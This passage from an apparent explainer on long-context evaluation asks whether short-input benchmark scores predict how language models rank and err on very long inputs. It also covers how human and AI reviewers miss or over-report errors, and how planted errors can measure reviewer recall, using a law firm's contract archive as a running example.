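The content of the lines mattered as well as their number. Guo and Guo varied the mix of events and filler at a fixed length and found that length alone could not explain the results. In their fitted model, an event line did about nine times as much damage as a filler line for Qwen2.5-7B and about four times as much for Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the damage came from events about other services or databases. A curve fitted on logs that are one third events would therefore overestimate performance on a log of the same length that is mostly events. The firm has the same problem if its test contracts contain a lot of standard wording and the archive is full of amendments.

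Stronger models also stay accurate on longer inputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right 95% of the time at 256 lines and 87% at 1,024, so its results up to 64 lines would probably have contained too few mistakes to fit any curve. As models improve, researchers need longer or harder inputs to see any decline.

### What a credible extrapolation should report

Readers first need to know how far a prediction extends beyond the data. The counting study extrapolated from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, a factor of five, and the log study extrapolated by a factor of four. Montgomery and colleagues went from 10,000 to roughly 90,000 tokens, a factor of nine. The archive is a hundred times as long as one of the firm's test contracts, so success in any of these studies would be weak support for a prediction about the archive. A report should also give the ranges of L and N separately, because the counting formula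 was much more accurate for untested values of N than for untested values of L.

The firm should report how many mistakes the short results contained and whether the error rate changed by more than chance would explain. Detecting a change takes a lot of data if errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, the firm would need about 86,000 clauses at each length. It would do better to test on harder clauses, because detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes only about 3,800 at each length, but it would then have to assume that easy clauses follow the same pattern.

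Researchers should list their candidate curves before they look at the long results, and publish the predictions from all of them. Guo and Guo recommend measuring at least six lengths and accepting a curve only if it predicts the AUC at each left-out length with an error below 0.05. That is a sensible minimum, but the curves for Qwen3-32B passed a similar check on short texts and still failed on longer ones. If several curves pass but give different predictions at the target length, the range of those predictions is a better answer than any one of them. In the opening example, the firm should expect between 14 and 74 errors.

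The report should compare the frozen curve with a forecast of no change. It should give the largest error and its direction as well as the RMSE, since a firm that plans for 14 errors and gets 74 is worse off than one that plans for 74 and gets 14. It should separately count answers that stop at an output limit or that a program can't read. It should also list results beyond the model's native window separately and state whether an extension method was on.

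The report also has to describe the added text, because a curve drawn against length alone can omit most of what causes the errors, as in Liu's retrieval experiments. A curve applies only to the model it was fitted to, since *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that small differences in how models are built can greatly change their results on long inputs without showing up in short tests.

The firm could run its own short-to-long test by joining its marked contracts, as described earlier. It would fit several curves to the results from inputs of up to 40,000 tokens and record each curve's prediction for a single input containing all 100 contracts. Then it would run that input and count the errors. If every curve missed badly, the firm would have no reason to trust them on other long inputs. If one was accurate, the firm would have some evidence for using it on similar contracts with the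 same model and settings.

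## Whether short-input scores predict which models do well on long inputs

A law firm choosing between two models only needs to know which would make fewer mistakes in the archive, not how many each would make. Suppose model A gets 0.5% of clauses wrong in short contracts and model B gets 1% wrong. If both rates quadruple on the archive, A makes 40 mistakes and B makes 80. A firm relying on the short test would underestimate both error rates by a factor of four but still choose the right model. If only A's rate quadruples, A makes 40 mistakes and B makes 20, so the firm would choose the wrong model.

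A short test can therefore rank models correctly for long inputs even if nobody can predict how any one model's score changes with input length. Fairly accurate predictions of that change may still not show which of two models is better if their scores are close.

Researchers test many models on both short and long inputs, then measure how well the short-input scores predict the long-input scores. R² is the share of the variation in long-input scores that short-input scores account for. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the order is the same at both lengths, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Both measures depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Almost any test will rank a tiny model below a leading one, so including both kinds of model makes short-input scores look more predictive.

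### Twenty-six similar models

*Cracks in the Foundation* describes a much harder case, using a set of 26 models called OlmPool, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained every model on the same 140 billion tokens of text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate. They then extended each model's context window to 64,000 tokens with the same second phase of training, on 10 billion tokens.

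The finished models were tested on HELMET, the collection of long-input tasks by Yen and colleagues, without the parts that a language model has to grade. Their scores on inputs of 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 out of 100. The table shows how well various measurements accounted for the differences in score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text.

| Measurement | R² with the score at 32,000 tokens |
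|---|---|
| Loss at the end of the second phase | 0.06 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks, before the second phase | 0.17 |
| Loss at the end of the first phase | 0.29 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before the second phase | 0.32 |
| Number of harmful design choices | 0.67 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, after the second phase | 0.89 |

The design choices were four features that save computing power or make training more stable. At least one of the Olmo, Llama and Qwen model families uses each of them:

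- The model rescales the vectors that its attention heads compare (QK norm), which helps prevent training from going wrong.
- Several attention heads share the same stored information about earlier tokens (grouped-query attention), which saves memory.
- Three of every four layers can see only the latest 4,096 tokens (sliding windows), which also saves memory.
- The first phase of training uses texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, which makes it faster.

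Apart from QK norm, each choice did little damage by itself, but some combinations did a lot. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The worst model combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and QK norm. Counting how many of the four features a model had gave an R² of 0.67, or 0.61 when the researchers predicted each model's score from the other 25 models. The 0.61 is still somewhat inflated, because they tried several predictors on the same models before choosing the count.

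The short benchmarks predicted so little partly because the models scored almost the same on them. Chance also had a large effect on the scores, which limited how well they could predict anything. Some models differed only in the random numbers that training started from, yet on the short tests the gap within such a pair could be as large as 58% of the gap between the best and worst models in the pool. On long-input tests after the second phase, the gap within a pair averaged 7.7%.

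The last row of the table, calculated from the published scores, matters most to customers because it covers finished models. Those models' scores at 8,000 tokens accounted for 89% of the differences in their scores at 32,000. The 0.32 comes from models that had not yet learned to read long texts, which a law firm would not buy. The experiment gives developers reason to distrust short-input scores, because they must choose a design before they can see how it copes with long inputs. It is weaker evidence against testing finished models on short inputs, as a customer would.

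Even so, the prediction got worse as inputs got longer, with an R² of 0.73 at 64,000 tokens. Two finished models scored 57.7 and 57.8 at 8,000 tokens, but 39.7 and 48.4 at 64,000.

These models were also small and had little training, since developers usually train on trillions of tokens. The researchers trained two of the designs on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the gap between them persisted. They also gave three designs a second phase five times as long. The worst design still scored lower than a design like Llama 3's did after a second phase of only a billion tokens. These results make it less likely that more training would remove the differences, but they cover only a few designs. Customers can't count the harmful features in Claude or GPT-6 anyway, because the developers don't publish such details.

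### Rankings up to a million tokens

In ATLAS, Huang and colleagues compared finished models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones of early 2026, at 8,000 tokens and at every doubling up to about a million. For each kind of task, they drew a line through a model's scores and divided the area under it by the range of lengths. This gives an average score in which each stretch of the line counts in proportion to the number of tokens it spans. In the score up to a million tokens, the stretch from 512,000 to a million has half the weight, and everything up to 128,000 has 12%.

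The overall score combines three groups of tasks with a harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards a model's weakest group. Huang and colleagues calculated this score once for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and once for lengths up to a million. Twenty of the 26 models changed rank between the two, seven of them by two places or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on the shorter range and Claude Opus 4.6 on the full range, while GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth.

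A customer could have predicted some of this from the models' context windows, without any test. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lists GPT-5.2's window as 400,000 tokens, so ATLAS must have cut the middle out of the model's two longest inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and its score fell from 66 points at 128,000 tokens to 54 at 256,000, the first input length above its limit.

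Most changes in rank were also small, with 13 of the 20 models moving by a single place. The two scores overlap because the full one includes the shorter lengths and a group of tasks whose length never changes. When this overlap is removed from the published results, models' averages up to 128,000 tokens still have a rank correlation of about 0.97 with their averages beyond that length.

Much of that correlation comes from the wide range of models, whose overall scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens ran from 33 to 78. The firm would be choosing among models near the top. Among the nine best, which scored within seven points of each other, the rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.80.

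Strong models generally lost a smaller share of their scores than weak ones, which tended to widen the gaps between them and helped preserve their order. Eleven of the 15 models that reasoned before answering lost less than 25%, while models without reasoning lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't show that reasoning reduces the loss, because developers also trained the two groups differently.

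However, the score covers lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and more than half its weight comes from lengths between 64,000 and 128,000, so it is hardly a short test. ATLAS shows that results at middle lengths predict results at extreme lengths well, but a firm that tests models on 4,000-token contracts has much less basis for predicting how they will do on long inputs.

### Starting from 8,000 tokens

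In the full HELMET results, the rank correlation between average scores at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens is 0.61 for 22 models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4 came first at 8,000 tokens and fourteenth at 128,000, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from fifth to second. The average combines tasks that get harder with length and tasks that get easier, such as answering questions about a novel when the 8,000-token version contains only part of it.

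Zeng and colleagues found no such relationship among the agents they tested. The agents did 15 kinds of office work, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same while adding courses, messages and records. They measured length as the number of tokens in everything an agent would need to look up, and ran each model 75 times per length. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

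| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
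| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the worst model at 8,000 tokens and the second best at 256,000. The rank correlation between scores at 8,000 tokens and scores at either of the two longest settings is about −0.15, so choosing a model by its short score would have worked no better than choosing at random.

Seven models are too few to establish a general rule. With 75 runs, a score near 75% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, so the order of the six models below Claude at 8,000 tokens is largely uncertain. Context window size explains some of the reversal at 256,000 tokens, where the two models with the largest windows came first and second. Adding courses and messages raises both L and N, and earlier experiments suggest that raising N does more damage.

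Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most of the agents also stopped looking up information when there was more to find. A short test could hardly reveal this failure, because at 8,000 tokens an agent that stops early may already have seen everything it needs.

### Short tests that everyone passes

Some short tests can't rank models because the scores are all near the maximum. In HELMET's tests of finding facts in artificial text, the open model Mistral Nemo scored 99.9 at 8,000 tokens, and ProLong, a research model built for long inputs, scored 99.4. At 128,000 tokens, Mistral Nemo scored 14.6 and ProLong scored 98.8.

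A short-input test can fail to distinguish models even when their scores are low. Llama 3.1 70B and an early version of GPT-4o both scored about 44 at 8,000 tokens when they had to answer questions and cite the passages they used. At 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 7.5 and GPT-4o scored 40.4. Measuring the 8,000-token scores more precisely would not have revealed that difference.

Harder questions can help distinguish models when their scores are too close to the maximum. On the easy questions in LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 85 out of 100. On the hard ones, GPT-5 led 79 to 68. Both results combine inputs from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so they show the effect of difficulty, not length. The firm's test has the same weakness as the easy questions. Two models with error rates of 0.5% and 0.7% would make about 10 and 14 mistakes on its 2,000 clauses,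 a difference that could easily be chance.

In LongBench Pro, most models' scores fell as inputs got longer, so a short test may not be enough to rank models on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall score, fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000.

### The same model on different tasks

A ranking also depends on the task. ATLAS measured decline separately for seven kinds. When the maximum input length rose from 128,000 to a million tokens, GLM-5's score fell 80.6% on finding the passages that answer a question but did not fall on learning from examples. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 on retrieving facts from a long conversation and from 75 to 31 on finding passages, but it still scored 98 on learning from examples over the full range.

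GPT-5.2's smaller window could explain some of the contrast, because cutting out the middle of an input can remove the one passage a model needs but still leaves plenty of examples to learn from. Truncation can't explain the similar contrast for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which accepts a million tokens.

Different tasks can also produce different rankings at the same length. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 came 18th of 26 on artificial tasks and sixth on more realistic ones, while GPT-5.2 came third on the artificial tasks and twelfth on the more realistic ones. Scores for understanding code had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with scores for retrieval. A firm choosing a model to review a large codebase would learn almost nothing from a retrieval ranking, even one based on inputs as long as its codebase.

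Needle tests have this problem in a milder form. Yen and colleagues compared 35 models at 128,000 tokens to see which artificial tests ranked them the same way as realistic tasks. The simplest needle test, finding one fact among unrelated essays, had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the realistic tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.44 for learning from examples to 0.76 for questions about long documents. The sample included both very small models and the best of their time, and such a wide range makes a fairly high correlation easy to get.

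Most models found the needle either almost every time or almost never, so the test split them into two groups but did little to rank the models within each. Hiding the needle among similar ones spread out the scores and raised the average correlation to 0.74. Questions that models had to answer from many related Wikipedia passages had the highest correlation, at 0.78. Yen and colleagues recommend this kind of question for quick checks during development because it is nearly as easy to lengthen as a needle test.

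Hiding a sentence about the Leeds warehouse in newspaper articles is therefore a poor test for the firm to use when choosing a model. Hiding the same sentence among 300 other leases would be better. Testing on marked contracts would be better still, because the model would have to do the actual job.

### Ability and loss

A model can do well on long inputs because it is good at the task or because it loses little as the input grows. An average over long inputs doesn't distinguish the two. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, proposed a measure called LongScore to separate them:

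LongScore = (score at the long length − base ability)/base ability

Base ability is the model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. A LongScore of −20% means the model lost a fifth of its short-input score. The table shows four open models, and its last two columns are averages over five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average long score | Average LongScore |
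|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The average scores on long inputs put the models in the same order as their base ability, so by that average alone, a short test would seem to predict long-input performance perfectly. But LongScore puts Llama 3.1 8B first and the two Qwen models last. On one task that involves finding and counting scattered facts, Qwen2.5-7B did better on short inputs and on average, but Llama 3.1 8B was ahead at 128,000 tokens and beyond.

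LongScore helps explain why a ranking changes, but it shouldn't decide which model the firm buys. Llama's score dropped less than the Qwen models' scores did, but its average was still lower. If the archive falls within the tested lengths, the firm should compare scores at the archive's length and ignore how much each model dropped from its short-input score.

Yang and colleagues warn that LongScore fluctuates a lot when a model's base ability is low, because it divides by base ability. Luck on the short test also distorts LongScore. If a model happens to get easy short questions, its base ability is overestimated, so it seems to lose more with length than it really does.

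A model that is nearly always right can also make many more errors with little effect on its LongScore. If its accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, its error rate doubles, but its LongScore is only −1%. If another model's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, its error rate rises by only a fifth, but its LongScore is about −2%. The first model has the better LongScore, although the second comes closer to the firm's assumption that the error rate stays the same.

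In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The website Agentpedia gives the card's GraphWalks results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model from the same year. GraphWalks lists the connections in a network and asks, for example, which points are a certain number of steps from a given one. The results are F1 scores out of 100.

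| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Relative loss | Growth in the shortfall from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 13% | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 21% | 2.3 times |

The models ranked in the same order at 256,000 tokens as at a million. Mythos 5's lead at a million tokens may only reflect the lead it already had at 256,000, because its shortfall from a perfect score grew by the same factor as Opus 4.8's. However, Mythos 5 lost a smaller share of its score, and by that measure it seems to cope better with length. In the same network test, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that lead directly to a given point.

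Neither result shows how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would compare on the archive. The firm could use its short contracts to eliminate clearly worse models, check that the archive fits in each remaining model's context window, and then test those models on the 100 marked contracts joined into one input. If errors are independent, the 2,000 answers would be enough to tell a model that makes 20 mistakes from one that makes 40, but not from one that makes 28.

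## What human readers miss

When the firm compares two models or tests a curve, it relies on lawyers to count the wrong answers. Besides missing some, the lawyers may raise false alarms, meaning that they report correct answers as wrong. If e is the true error rate, r is the lawyers' recall and f is the share of correct answers that they report as wrong, then:

reported error rate = e × r + (1 − e) × f

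Low recall doesn't distort the trend if it is equally low at every length. If the lawyers raise no false alarms and catch 30% of the errors in both short contracts and archives, they will underestimate both error rates, but the reported rate will still double when the true rate does. The reported trend will be wrong if recall or the share of false alarms changes with length.

### A rising error rate that looks flat

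Suppose lawyers check 2,000 of the model's answers at each of three input lengths: single contracts, bundles of ten contracts, and a whole archive. An answer about a single contract is easy to check because the relevant text is within a few pages. In the archive, a lawyer may have to find an amendment hundreds of pages away to see that an answer is wrong, so recall, the share of wrong answers the lawyers catch, falls. For simplicity, the lawyers in this example never mark a correct answer as wrong.

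| Input length | True error rate | Wrong answers | Lawyers' recall | Errors found | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1.25% | 25 | 80% | 20 | 1% |
| 40,000 tokens | 2% | 40 | 50% | 20 | 1% |
| 400,000 tokens | 4% | 80 | 25% | 20 | 1% |

The true error rate more than triples, but the reported rate stays at 1%. A short-to-long test wouldn't reveal the problem. A curve fitted to the first two reported rates would predict 1% for the archive, and the lawyers would then report 1%. The firm would conclude that its extrapolation works, even though 60 wrong answers remain undetected.

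The recall figures are hypothetical, but 25% is plausible for experts. Reviewers of scientific papers have had recall about that low on documents far shorter than an archive.

### Summaries that are mostly right

People who judge a whole output at once may also apply a looser standard than the one they were given. Researchers call a summary faithful if the source document supports every sentence in it, so one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. But most collections of labeled summaries contain only one verdict per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people pass a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

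To test this, they had five small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families label every sentence in four datasets. A sentence scored 1 if the model labeled it as supported by the source and 0 if not. They then combined each summary's scores by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their verdicts should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

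The verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges in two datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. The differences were mostly small. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on the HaluEval dataset were 0.39 with the minimum and 0.47 with the mean.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, strict readers would still agree more with the minimum than with the mean as long as the judge's error rate stayed below a threshold. They labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges' error rates, which ranged from about 10% to 29%, were below the threshold in every dataset.

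They also looked for summaries that had passed as faithful even though all five judges flagged a sentence. They checked a sample of the flagged sentences against the source, and the last column of the table shows how many they confirmed as errors.

| Dataset | Average sentences per summary | Judges favouring the mean | Passed summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
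| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

These samples are so small that five confirmed errors out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%. The researchers also did the checking themselves. They hid the judges' scores but labeled only flagged sentences, so they could tell that the judges had objected to each one. This method also can't find errors that the judges missed. In a separate sample from AggreFact-CNN, the researchers found both good and bad sentences in 28% of summaries, while the judges found both in only 14%.

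The two datasets with the most consistent results, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, are the least informative about human readers. Zhang and colleagues treat HaluEval's verdicts as human, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists its annotator as ChatGPT. Many of the HaluEval errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed were stray website text in summaries taken from news pages. In AggreFact-Other, they found 54% of the sentences they sampled too fragmentary or unclear to label. The two rules give different verdicts only on summaries that mix good and bad sentences, and only about 4% of the sampled summaries did.

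Excluding HaluEval, the researchers still confirmed 37 of 51 flagged sentences as errors. That is good evidence that people pass summaries containing false statements, but the evidence that they do so by averaging is weaker. The small correlation gaps in AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that annotators there were strict. In a simulation of DiverSumm, there was no gap even when 40% of the verdicts followed a looser rule that passed any summary with at least half its sentences right.

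That looser rule would hide the effect of length on the flawless rate. Suppose each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A strict reader would pass 86% of three-sentence summaries and 36% of 20-sentence ones. A reader who passes anything at least half right would pass 99% of the short summaries and nearly all of the long ones. The true flawless rate would fall by more than half while the reported rate rose slightly. The study didn't test whether people also become more lenient with longer summaries.

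The firm can avoid part of this problem by having lawyers mark each answer separately. But lawyers can still miss an error in an answer that is mostly right. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues took sentences that people had marked individually and split each into about five smaller claims. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences people had approved in one dataset and 9.8% in another. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second.

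Readers approved one sentence that gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another that said a city would provide land for housing when the source only recommended approving the terms. Lawyers could easily miss similar errors in the firm's answers. Each answer states who owes what to whom and by when, and a lawyer may overlook a wrong date because the other three parts are correct.

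### Correct answers marked as wrong

Careless readers can also make an error rate look too high. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to find errors in short promotional texts that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Each worker checked eight texts plus two attention checks with obvious errors, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

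The workers' main mistake was marking passages that had no errors. They reported errors in 42% of the texts, but when experts at the hotel-search company trivago examined 60 of the marked passages, they found nothing wrong in 32. These false reports were more common with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description assumed the model had made it up, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

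This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Pairs of workers also agreed slightly more on the longer descriptions (an F1 score of 0.34 for overlapping passages) than on the shorter ones (0.28). Agreement was poor in both groups, and two workers can wrongly flag the same passage.

Even a small increase in false alarms can distort a low error rate, because readers have so many correct answers to misjudge. Suppose the model gets 20 of 2,000 answers wrong at every length, and the lawyers always find 16 of those errors. If they also mark 0.2% of the correct answers as wrong in short contracts, they add 4 false alarms and report 20 errors. If that share rises to 1.2% in the archive, they add 24 false alarms and report 40 errors, so the model's error rate seems to double although it hasn't changed.

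False alarms take less work to correct than missed errors. A second lawyer can recheck the 40 reported answers in an afternoon or so, but finding the four missed errors would mean searching the other 1,960 answers.

Readers may also disagree because the standard is unclear. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, an article says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A reader who follows golf would accept this, while another might mark it as unsupported. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of the summary sentences they studied depended on outside knowledge. By comparison, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful. Whether readers accept outside knowledge could therefore change the reported error rate as much as a large increase in length would. The firm should settle such questions before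 marking starts and apply the same rule at every length.

### How many errors experts find

The firm's lawyers are better qualified than crowd workers and have more reason to be careful. Medical journals provide some evidence of how well experts find errors. In an experiment published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) and two colleagues planted eight errors in a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 responded. According to Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, the median reviewer found two of the eight errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

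Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the test on a larger scale with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each received three papers, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received training between papers, in person or from a self-study package, but the training made little difference.

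The reviewers did more than skim. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such experiments, gives average reviewing times of 109 minutes without training and 117 with it.

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, since their job is to advise an editor on whether to publish. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer who took part in a *BMJ* experiment that planted eight errors in a paper. The reviewer had considered the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. A lawyer who finds several wrong dates in the model's work might also send it back without checking the rest.

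But stopping early can't explain all the missed errors. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the most commonly detected flaw, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. A reviewer who had noticed such a serious flaw would have had little reason to leave it out of the review and let the paper through.

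The firm's lawyers may have a higher recall than about 30%. Spotting a flawed study design takes different skills from comparing a date with a contract, and a lawyer with a list of 2,000 answers knows exactly what to check. The experiments also used papers of ordinary length, so they don't show whether recall falls as documents grow. Even so, given these results, the firm can't assume that its lawyers find most errors just because they are experts. It would have to measure their recall, which it could do by planting errors of its own.

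Experts can miss errors even when finding them is their only task. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), three researchers judged whether summaries of stories were faithful and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the study's regular annotators had judged faithful, but missed 11 that those annotators had caught. An evaluation that treated the experts' verdicts as the truth would count those 11 correct reports as false alarms.

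### What it costs to check a whole book

A lawyer could catch more errors by spending longer on each answer, but the time needed rises quickly with long documents. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check summaries of 26 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens each. To save reading time, they hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. GPT-4 broke five summaries of each book into a total of 3,158 separate claims, and the readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

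Each book took about 11 hours and cost $200, for a total of $5,200, or $40 per summary. Reading a book of this length at 250 words a minute would have added about six hours. The readers checked around 11 claims an hour. At that pace, the firm's lawyers would need about 180 hours to check the 2,000 answers, plus almost 19 hours to read the archive. They would probably need less time, because a question about one clause is easier to settle than a claim about a character's motives. But readers had to reason indirectly from the story to disprove half of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed. Checking an answer about a lease could require similar work if the answer depends on several later amendments.

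Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that people who already know a book and judge from memory can check only surface-level claims and struggle with fine details. In a contract, those details matter most.

The cost also limits how many long documents researchers can check. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) used human evaluation only for summaries of one book, because hiring several people to read and understand more books or legal documents would have been too expensive. Error rates for the longest inputs matter most for an extrapolation, but they can therefore be based on the fewest documents as well as the hardest marking.

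Newer projects still need a lot of human work. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of novels. Sixteen specialists in Chinese language and literature prepared the summaries, with one drafting each summary and two others revising it. Two researchers then marked the false sentences and explained what was wrong with each, working with pairs of summaries to check one against the other. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence took longer than any other part of marking, so they built a tool that highlights the passages most likely to be relevant. Such a tool could save the firm many hours, but a lawyer who trusts it may overlook evidence that it fails to highlight.

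Deng and colleagues divided 16 novels into passages of about 4,000 tokens and wrote questions that a model could answer from a single passage. The models received the entire book, but the people checking their answers needed to read only the passage. Even then, the majority judgment of three crowd workers on whether a sentence was supported matched the experts' judgment only 67.8% of the time. GPT-4o's judgments matched the experts' 91.6% of the time when it had just the passage, while those of an earlier automated method, also using GPT-4o, matched 52.9% of the time with the full book.

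Shorter passages make checking more accurate only if they contain all the relevant evidence. For example, a model might say that the lease on a Leeds warehouse ends on 4 March 2031, when an amendment elsewhere in the archive moved the date to 2029. The answer would look correct to a lawyer who saw only the lease.

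## Measuring missed errors with planted errors and known answers

The firm can measure its lawyers' recall with planted errors, as the *BMJ* experiments did with reviewers. It can then use the result to estimate how many of the model's real mistakes its lawyers missed:

1. A lawyer confirms that 50 of the model's answers are correct, then makes each one wrong, for example by moving a lease's end date from 2031 to 2029.
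2. Other lawyers, who don't know which answers their colleague changed, review the full set.
3. The firm counts how many of the 50 planted errors they found, which gives their recall.
4. Somebody checks the other errors they reported and discards the false alarms.
5. The firm divides the number of real errors found by the recall.

Suppose the lawyers find 12 real errors and 30 of the 50 planted ones, a recall of 60%. The estimated number of real errors is 12/0.6, or 20, of which they missed 8.

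This assumes that the lawyers catch real errors as often as planted ones. If they catch only 30% of the real errors, the same report would mean that there are 40 real errors and the lawyers missed 28.

The estimate also depends on chance. Lawyers who find 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true recall of about 46% to 72%, so the total number of real errors could be 17 to 26, given the 12 they found. The range is wider when recall is low. If the lawyers find only 12 of 50 planted errors in the archive and 20 real ones, the estimate is 83 real errors, with a range of roughly 53 to 140. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range, but the lawyers would be reviewing much worse answers than the model produced. They might search harder after finding so many mistakes, or give up early.

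The firm has to measure recall separately at each input length. In the earlier example, the lawyers found 20 wrong answers at all three lengths because their recall fell from 80% to 50% to 25%. The firm could have used planted errors to detect this fall, then divided 20 by the recall at each length to get the true counts of 25, 40 and 80.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Most of the recent experiments with planted errors test AI systems that review scientific papers. Their results matter to the firm if it wants a second model to check the first one's answers.

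In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both numbers needed for the estimate, recall and precision. In their checker, one call to GPT-5 lists the objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second call removes false alarms. To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers they had co-written and planted six mistakes in each copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes. To measure precision, they ran it on published papers, reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported across 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83%).

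Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 real mistakes in the 60 papers, 175 of which the checker missed. Because the 0.6 is based on only 90 planted mistakes, the total could easily be anywhere from 380 to 530. The 60 papers were also worse than average, because the researchers chose them from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake.

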